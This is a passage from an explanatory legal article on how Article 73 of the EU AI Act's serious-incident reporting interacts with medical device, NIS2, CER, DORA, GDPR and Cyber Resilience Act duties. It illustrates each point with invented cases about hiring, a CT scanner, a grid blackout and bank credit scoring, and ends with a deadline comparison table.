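The company must report to the market surveillance authorities of the countries where the incident occurred, so it sends reports to Czechia, Italy and Poland. No lead authority can accept one report for all three. The company is based in Austria, but it reports to the Austrian authority only if the tool also discriminated there. If the company doesn't know exactly where an incident occurred, the draft uses the deployer's place of business. For example, if a woman in Slovakia applied online to a firm in Prague, the report would go to the Czech authority.

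Under Article 73(7), each authority must then inform the national bodies that enforce fundamental rights, described in Article 77. These include data protection authorities and equality bodies (Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler, 2025, *Article 77. Powers of authorities protecting fundamental rights*). This step may matter a great deal to the rejected women. Article 73 doesn't require anyone to tell them what happened, but an equality body can investigate the employers or help the women bring complaints.

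Under the original Article 77, these bodies could request documentation about Annex III systems and had to tell the market surveillance authority when they did. Since the 2026 amendment, they make the request to that authority, which must get the material from the provider or deployer where necessary. This adds a step, but the right now covers information as well as documents and is no longer limited to Annex III. The bodies also keep any powers they have under other laws to question companies directly.

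If the documents aren't enough to determine whether the tool discriminates, an equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests. Testers could submit pairs of CVs that are identical except for a year of parental leave. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler point out that Article 77 doesn't specify what kinds of testing these bodies can require.

### If the company also built the model

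If the Austrian company also developed the general-purpose AI model on which its tool runs, the amended Article 75(1) gives the AI Office exclusive responsibility for supervising the company's compliance for this tool. The same applies if another company in the same corporate group developed the model, but not if an unrelated firm did.

Under Article 75(1a), the company sends its report to the AI Office instead of the three national authorities. The deadlines in Article 73 still apply, with any necessary changes. The AI Office must promptly pass the relevant information to the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is situated, which in this case is Austria. Article 75(1a) doesn't mention the authorities in Czechia, Italy and Poland, where the harm occurred.

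Those three authorities may still hear from the employers, which remain under national supervision and must report serious incidents they identify. An authority with well-founded reasons to suspect a breach can ask the AI Office to act, but the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. Article 73(7) still applies, so the AI Office should inform the bodies that protect fundamental rights, presumably in the countries affected.

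Some systems stay with national authorities even when the same company developed the model:

- systems related to products under the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices;
- the critical infrastructure systems in point 2 of Annex III;
- systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide, insofar as Article 74(6) covers them;
- systems for the administration of justice.

Recruitment tools are not on this list. The AI Office is also responsible for systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, whoever built the model. The AI Office would therefore be responsible for a hiring tool integrated into LinkedIn, which the EU has designated a very large online platform.

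The change of supervisor also makes missing the deadline riskier. National authorities may struggle to impose the EU-level fines for a late report. Under Article 75c, the AI Office can impose them for breaches of any applicable provision, whether or not Article 99(4) lists it, after sending the company its preliminary findings. If two companies missed the same deadline for the same kind of discrimination, only the one that built its own model would clearly face an EU-level fine.

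The separate duty in Article 55(1)(c) covers only general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the Austrian company's model probably isn't one. Reports under this duty are due "without undue delay" rather than within a fixed number of days, whether or not a high-risk system is involved. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 to the AI Office. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required this, while Bastians and Herbosch argue that the incident was reportable. The question is difficult partly because Article 3(49) defines "serious incident" only for AI systems, not for models, as the Commission acknowledges in its draft on Article 73. The draft refers model providers to a code of practice and separate guidelines. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, about a different incident that OpenAI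 did not formally report, also notes that the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be.

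## A medical scanner, a power grid and a bank: when other EU laws also require a report

Several other EU laws require companies to report incidents, and some high-risk AI systems fall under them. Article 73 addresses this overlap for medical devices in paragraph 10, and in paragraph 9 for Annex III systems whose providers already have an "equivalent" duty to report under another EU law. In both cases, the AI Act requires the provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights, and the other law governs the rest. The three examples below are invented.

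### A scanner misses a tumour

In September 2028, a Danish manufacturer starts selling a CT scanner with built-in software that flags possible lung tumours. A month later, at a hospital in Lyon, the software flags nothing on a man's scan, and the radiologist finds nothing either. On Monday 12 March 2029, the hospital tells the manufacturer that the man has a tumour that was visible on the first scan and has since spread.

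This would normally be a serious incident under the AI Act, because an AI system has indirectly led to serious harm to a person's health. But Article 73(10) limits reports about medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights, so the manufacturer reports the harm under Article 87 of the Medical Device Regulation instead. The time limits there look familiar: 15 days in general, 10 days for a death and 2 days for the most urgent cases. There are two differences:

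- The 10-day limit also covers an "unanticipated serious deterioration" in someone's health, for which the AI Act would allow 15 days.
- The 2-day limit is for serious threats to public health. A software update that stopped every scanner in Europe from detecting a common type of tumour might be one.

Medical device law also covers near misses, which the AI Act dropped, so the manufacturer might have had to report the software's failure even if a second radiologist had caught the tumour in time.

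Device law may be narrower in another respect. The European Commission's draft guidance notes that device law defines an incident mainly as a malfunction or a deterioration in a device's performance. Suppose the scanner's software misses a tumour, but the manufacturer's documentation accurately states that it misses 4% of them. The manufacturer could argue that the scanner worked as described and that there was no incident. Article 73 would not require a report of the miss either, because paragraph 10 applies to every medical device, whether or not device law requires a report in a particular case. The manufacturer would still have to report a significant rise in the number of such misses, under a separate duty to report trends.

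Once the manufacturer has reported, device law is at least as strict as the AI Act. Article 89 of the Medical Device Regulation requires the manufacturer to investigate and bans it from altering the device before telling the authority. Article 73(6) of the AI Act imposes these duties in nearly the same words. Article 89 also requires a final report on the findings, which Article 73 does not.

If the software missed tumours twice as often in women as in men, that could breach EU law on equal treatment. The manufacturer would then have to report it under the AI Act, to whichever authority the member state has chosen for this purpose. The European Commission's draft has a space for an example of such a case, but the Commission has not yet filled it in.

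This remaining duty may also disappear. In December 2025, the Commission proposed a revision of device law that would move medical devices from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where Article 73 does not apply. The legislators left devices in Section A when they amended the AI Act in July 2026, so paragraph 10 applies for now.

The manufacturer must therefore report the man's case to the French device authority by Thursday 22 March, ten days after the hospital's call. If it had anticipated this kind of harm, it may have until 27 March. It does not have to report under Article 73 unless it finds a discriminatory pattern.

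### Control software causes a blackout

A software company in Tallinn supplies a Portuguese grid operator with an AI system that protects substations from overload. On the evening of Monday 5 February 2029, the system miscalculates the load on a large transformer. The transformer overheats and burns out, and 200,000 homes lose power. The operator reroutes electricity and restores power within nine hours, but a replacement transformer may take two years to arrive.

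The two-day limit applies only if the disruption was both serious and irreversible. Seriousness is the easier condition to meet. The Commission's draft examples include an imminent threat to life, the destruction of key infrastructure and "disruption in social and economic activities", the last of which describes almost any blackout.

"Irreversible" excludes far more. The blackout of April 2025 cut power to most of Spain and Portugal, but operators restored it within about a day. Had an AI system caused it, the two-day limit would probably not have applied, though the provider would still have had to report any deaths within ten days. The draft's examples of irreversible disruption are more lasting:

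- damage that requires rebuilding, or the loss of specialised equipment that is not readily available;
- contamination of water, soil or air;
- the permanent loss of essential records, such as patient data or civil registries;
- the loss of a substation, rail junction or similar node that would take years to replace;
- the loss of a satellite that would take years to replace.

The burnt-out transformer fits the first example and perhaps the fourth. But under the Act, the disruption itself must be irreversible, whereas most of the draft's examples concern lasting damage. The company could argue that the disruption ended when the grid was working again by morning, even though the transformer was beyond repair. It would still have to report within 15 days, because a destroyed transformer is serious harm to property.

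On Monday night, nobody knows whether engineers can repair the transformer. The Commission advises providers in this position to submit an initial report within the two-day deadline, here by the end of Wednesday.

The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main law on the cybersecurity of important services, requires the grid operator to report significant incidents to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) or another competent authority. A software fault can count even without an attack if it severely disrupts the service. The operator must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. If Portugal has designated the operator as a critical entity, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER) also requires it to notify the competent authority within 24 hours.

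### Does the software company have to report too?

The Commission's draft gives two answers that are hard to reconcile. In paragraphs 57 and 60, the Commission reasons that the infrastructure sectors in Annex III, such as electricity, water and road traffic, also fall under CER and NIS2, so only breaches of fundamental rights remain reportable for AI systems in these sectors. Its examples include a system that cuts power to low-income areas first and one that delays replacing water pipes in neighbourhoods with many residents from ethnic minorities. On this view, the Tallinn company doesn't have to report the blackout.

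Paragraphs 17 and 18 support the opposite conclusion. Paragraph 17 covers a provider that has itself reported a severe disruption under NIS2. Paragraph 18 covers a provider that learns that an operator has reported such a disruption and that the provider's AI system caused it, which is almost exactly the Tallinn company's situation. In both cases, the Commission considers the event a serious incident under the AI Act if the disruption is irreversible.

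Paragraphs 17 and 18 could be read as covering only the definition, so that the blackout is a serious incident but the company is exempt from reporting it. On that reading, the Commission's advice to file an initial report within two days would have little point. The two-day limit for infrastructure would apply only to high-risk systems outside the infrastructure category in Annex III, such as a welfare system that irretrievably corrupts a civil registry.

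The text of Article 73(9), which the European Commission reproduces on its Article 73 page, also counts against the broad exemption. It requires the provider itself to be subject to an equivalent duty, so a duty on the provider's customer isn't enough. NIS2 binds a grid operator, but it doesn't bind a company merely for selling software to one, though it might if the company also ran the system for the operator as a managed service. The Commission uses a narrower test for banks and central government, which it exempts only "insofar as these bodies are obliged to report". The Commission's argument from CER fails even for operators of digital infrastructure, because Article 8 of that directive exempts them from the duty to notify.

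The best argument for the broad exemption is that the operator already reports the blackout to the state. But the operator may know only that the transformer burnt out, while the provider can find out what is wrong with the software and knows who else uses it. The exemption would also remove far more than duplicate reports. If control software at a waterworks floods a chamber and drowns a technician without interrupting the supply, NIS2 and CER may not require a report, because they mainly cover disrupted services. Under the broad exemption, the provider would not have to report the death under the AI Act either.

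The company should therefore send an initial report to the Portuguese market surveillance authority by Wednesday 7 February. The operator sends its early warning, and any CER notification, by Tuesday evening. Its fuller NIS2 notification is due by Thursday evening, and its final report a month after that. As the deployer, it must also alert the company and the market surveillance authority. If the operator had built the software itself, it would be the provider as well, and Article 73(9) would probably limit its reporting of the blackout to NIS2 and CER.

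### A bank rejects applicants from minority districts

A Belgian bank starts using a new credit-scoring model in January 2028 that takes postcodes into account. On Monday 4 September, an internal review shows that the model rejects 50% of applicants from five districts where most residents belong to ethnic minorities, compared with 30% of applicants from elsewhere with the same incomes and debts.

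Banks already report incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers information and communication technology (ICT) in the financial sector. A bank must send its supervisor an initial notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. It must then send an intermediate report within 72 hours of the initial notification, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one.

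None of this helps the rejected applicants, because DORA defines an ICT-related incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of network and information systems. An attacker who altered the model could cause such an incident. But here the bank's systems are secure, its data is accurate and the model is running as designed, so the problem is in the design.

The bank's DORA duties don't exempt it from reporting the discrimination under the AI Act, because the exemption in Article 73(9) never covers breaches of fundamental rights. The European Commission includes a model that uses postcodes in this way among its examples of what remains reportable. The draft's wording is confusing here because it makes the exemption depend on whether "AI systems" count as financial entities, when it presumably means their providers.

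It makes a difference whether the bank built the model or bought it:

- **If the bank built it,** the bank is the provider and reports to the market surveillance authority, which for a bank's credit scoring is normally the financial supervisor. It has until Tuesday 19 September.
- **If the bank bought it,** the software supplier has to report, and has until the same date if the bank tells it about the problem on 4 September. The bank, as deployer, must alert the supplier immediately and then the authority. If the supplier also built the general-purpose model behind the system, its report goes to the AI Office.

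A supplier that isn't a financial entity has no duty to report under DORA, so it can't use the exemption on that basis and must report all four kinds of harm. This makes little practical difference for credit scoring, which is much more likely to violate someone's rights than to injure them or damage their property.

A bank that uses a model it built itself might also argue, though weakly, that the reporting duty doesn't cover it. Article 73(1) covers systems "placed on the Union market", and the bank doesn't supply its model to anyone. But the exemption in Article 73(9) refers to systems "placed on the market or put into service", and putting a system into service includes using it oneself. The exemption wouldn't need the words "or put into service" if the duty never covered such systems. Clearer wording in Article 73(1) would have avoided the problem.

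### Data breaches and security flaws

An AI incident can also involve a leak of personal data. If someone steals the bank's loan applications, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the bank to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the theft is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. A large enough leak might also be a breach of fundamental rights under the AI Act. In its draft, the Commission acknowledges this possible overlap and promises to explain later how the duties fit together.

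The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of hardware and software products, is a harder case. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Many providers of high-risk AI systems are manufacturers under that act. If its reporting duty counted as "equivalent" under Article 73(9), they would no longer have to report deaths, injuries or damage under the AI Act, even when no security problem was involved. For example, a provider could avoid reporting under Article 73 that its emergency-call system had ranked a heart attack too low.

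That can't be the purpose of the exemption. It seems better to treat another reporting duty as equivalent only if it covers the harm in question. The Commission probably agrees, because it lists the Cyber Resilience Act among the laws that may overlap with Article 73, not among those that trigger the exemption. But neither the AI Act nor the Commission's draft defines "equivalent".

### Lifts, toys, vehicles and machinery

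Most products in Section A of Annex I have no exemption like the one for medical devices. If a faulty AI safety component in a lift or toy injures a child, the provider must report under Article 73, and may have to report the same event under the law for that product.

However, under the 2026 amendment, AI that only improves a lift's convenience or efficiency isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The reporting duty therefore covers software that stops the doors from closing on someone, but probably not software that shortens waiting times.

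The amendment also requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where product laws already offer equivalent protection, so that it can limit some of the AI Act's requirements for Section A products. This power does not cover Article 73, so lift and toy makers may get relief from other paperwork but still have to file two reports.

Vehicles and aircraft are in Section B, so Article 73 doesn't apply to their AI systems, and any duty to report comes from the laws on those products. The 2026 amendment moved machinery to Section B too, although the draft guidance still groups it with lifts and toys. The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including ones that reflect Article 73, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. If the Commission meets that date, makers of AI-controlled factory robots will have a similar duty to report under that regulation.

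### A single entry point, but not for AI incidents

In November 2025, the Commission proposed a single EU portal for incident reports, to be run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the 2026 amendment to the AI Act. The portal would accept reports under NIS2, the GDPR, DORA and CER, but Telefónica's *Regulatory Simplification* notes that AI incident reports are "not yet included". In February 2026, the industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) asked for the portal to cover the AI Act too.

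Even for the laws it covers, the portal would leave some reporting rules unchanged. Under NIS2, for example, the law firm Kennedys says in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* that the time limits and the events that trigger a report would stay the same.

The portal may never exist in that form. According to Agence Europe, several member states objected that it would be complex and could put national security at risk. In October 2026, the Council, which represents the member states, adopted a position that would replace the portal with an entry point in each country and an EU-level information point (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament agrees its own position.

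The information point could still be useful to AI providers. In an earlier paper to the Council of the EU, six member states suggested an ENISA website that would map all mandatory incident reporting and link to the right authorities. A site like that should include Article 73 reports, even if providers have to file them elsewhere.

For now, each report goes to its own authority. The time limits start when the reporting party becomes aware of the event, unless the table gives another starting point.

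| Law | Who reports | What they report | To whom | Latest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider | Serious incidents (only rights breaches where paragraph 9 or 10 applies) | Market surveillance authority or AI Office; for devices, the authority the country has chosen | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for irreversible infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement |
| Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturer | Serious incidents, including some near misses | National device authority | 15 days; 10 for a death or unanticipated serious deterioration; 2 for a serious public health threat |
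| NIS2 | Essential or important entity | Significant incidents | CSIRT or competent authority | 24 hours; 72 hours; final report one month after the 72-hour notification |
| CER | Critical entity | Significant actual or potential disruption of an essential service | Competent authority | 24 hours |
| DORA | Financial entity | Major ICT-related incidents | Financial supervisor | 4 hours after classification and within 24 hours of awareness; 72 hours after the first notification; one month after the intermediate report |
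| GDPR | Organisation that controls the data | Personal data breaches, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Data protection authority | 72 hours |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer | Actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | CSIRT and ENISA | 24 hours; 72 hours; final report later |
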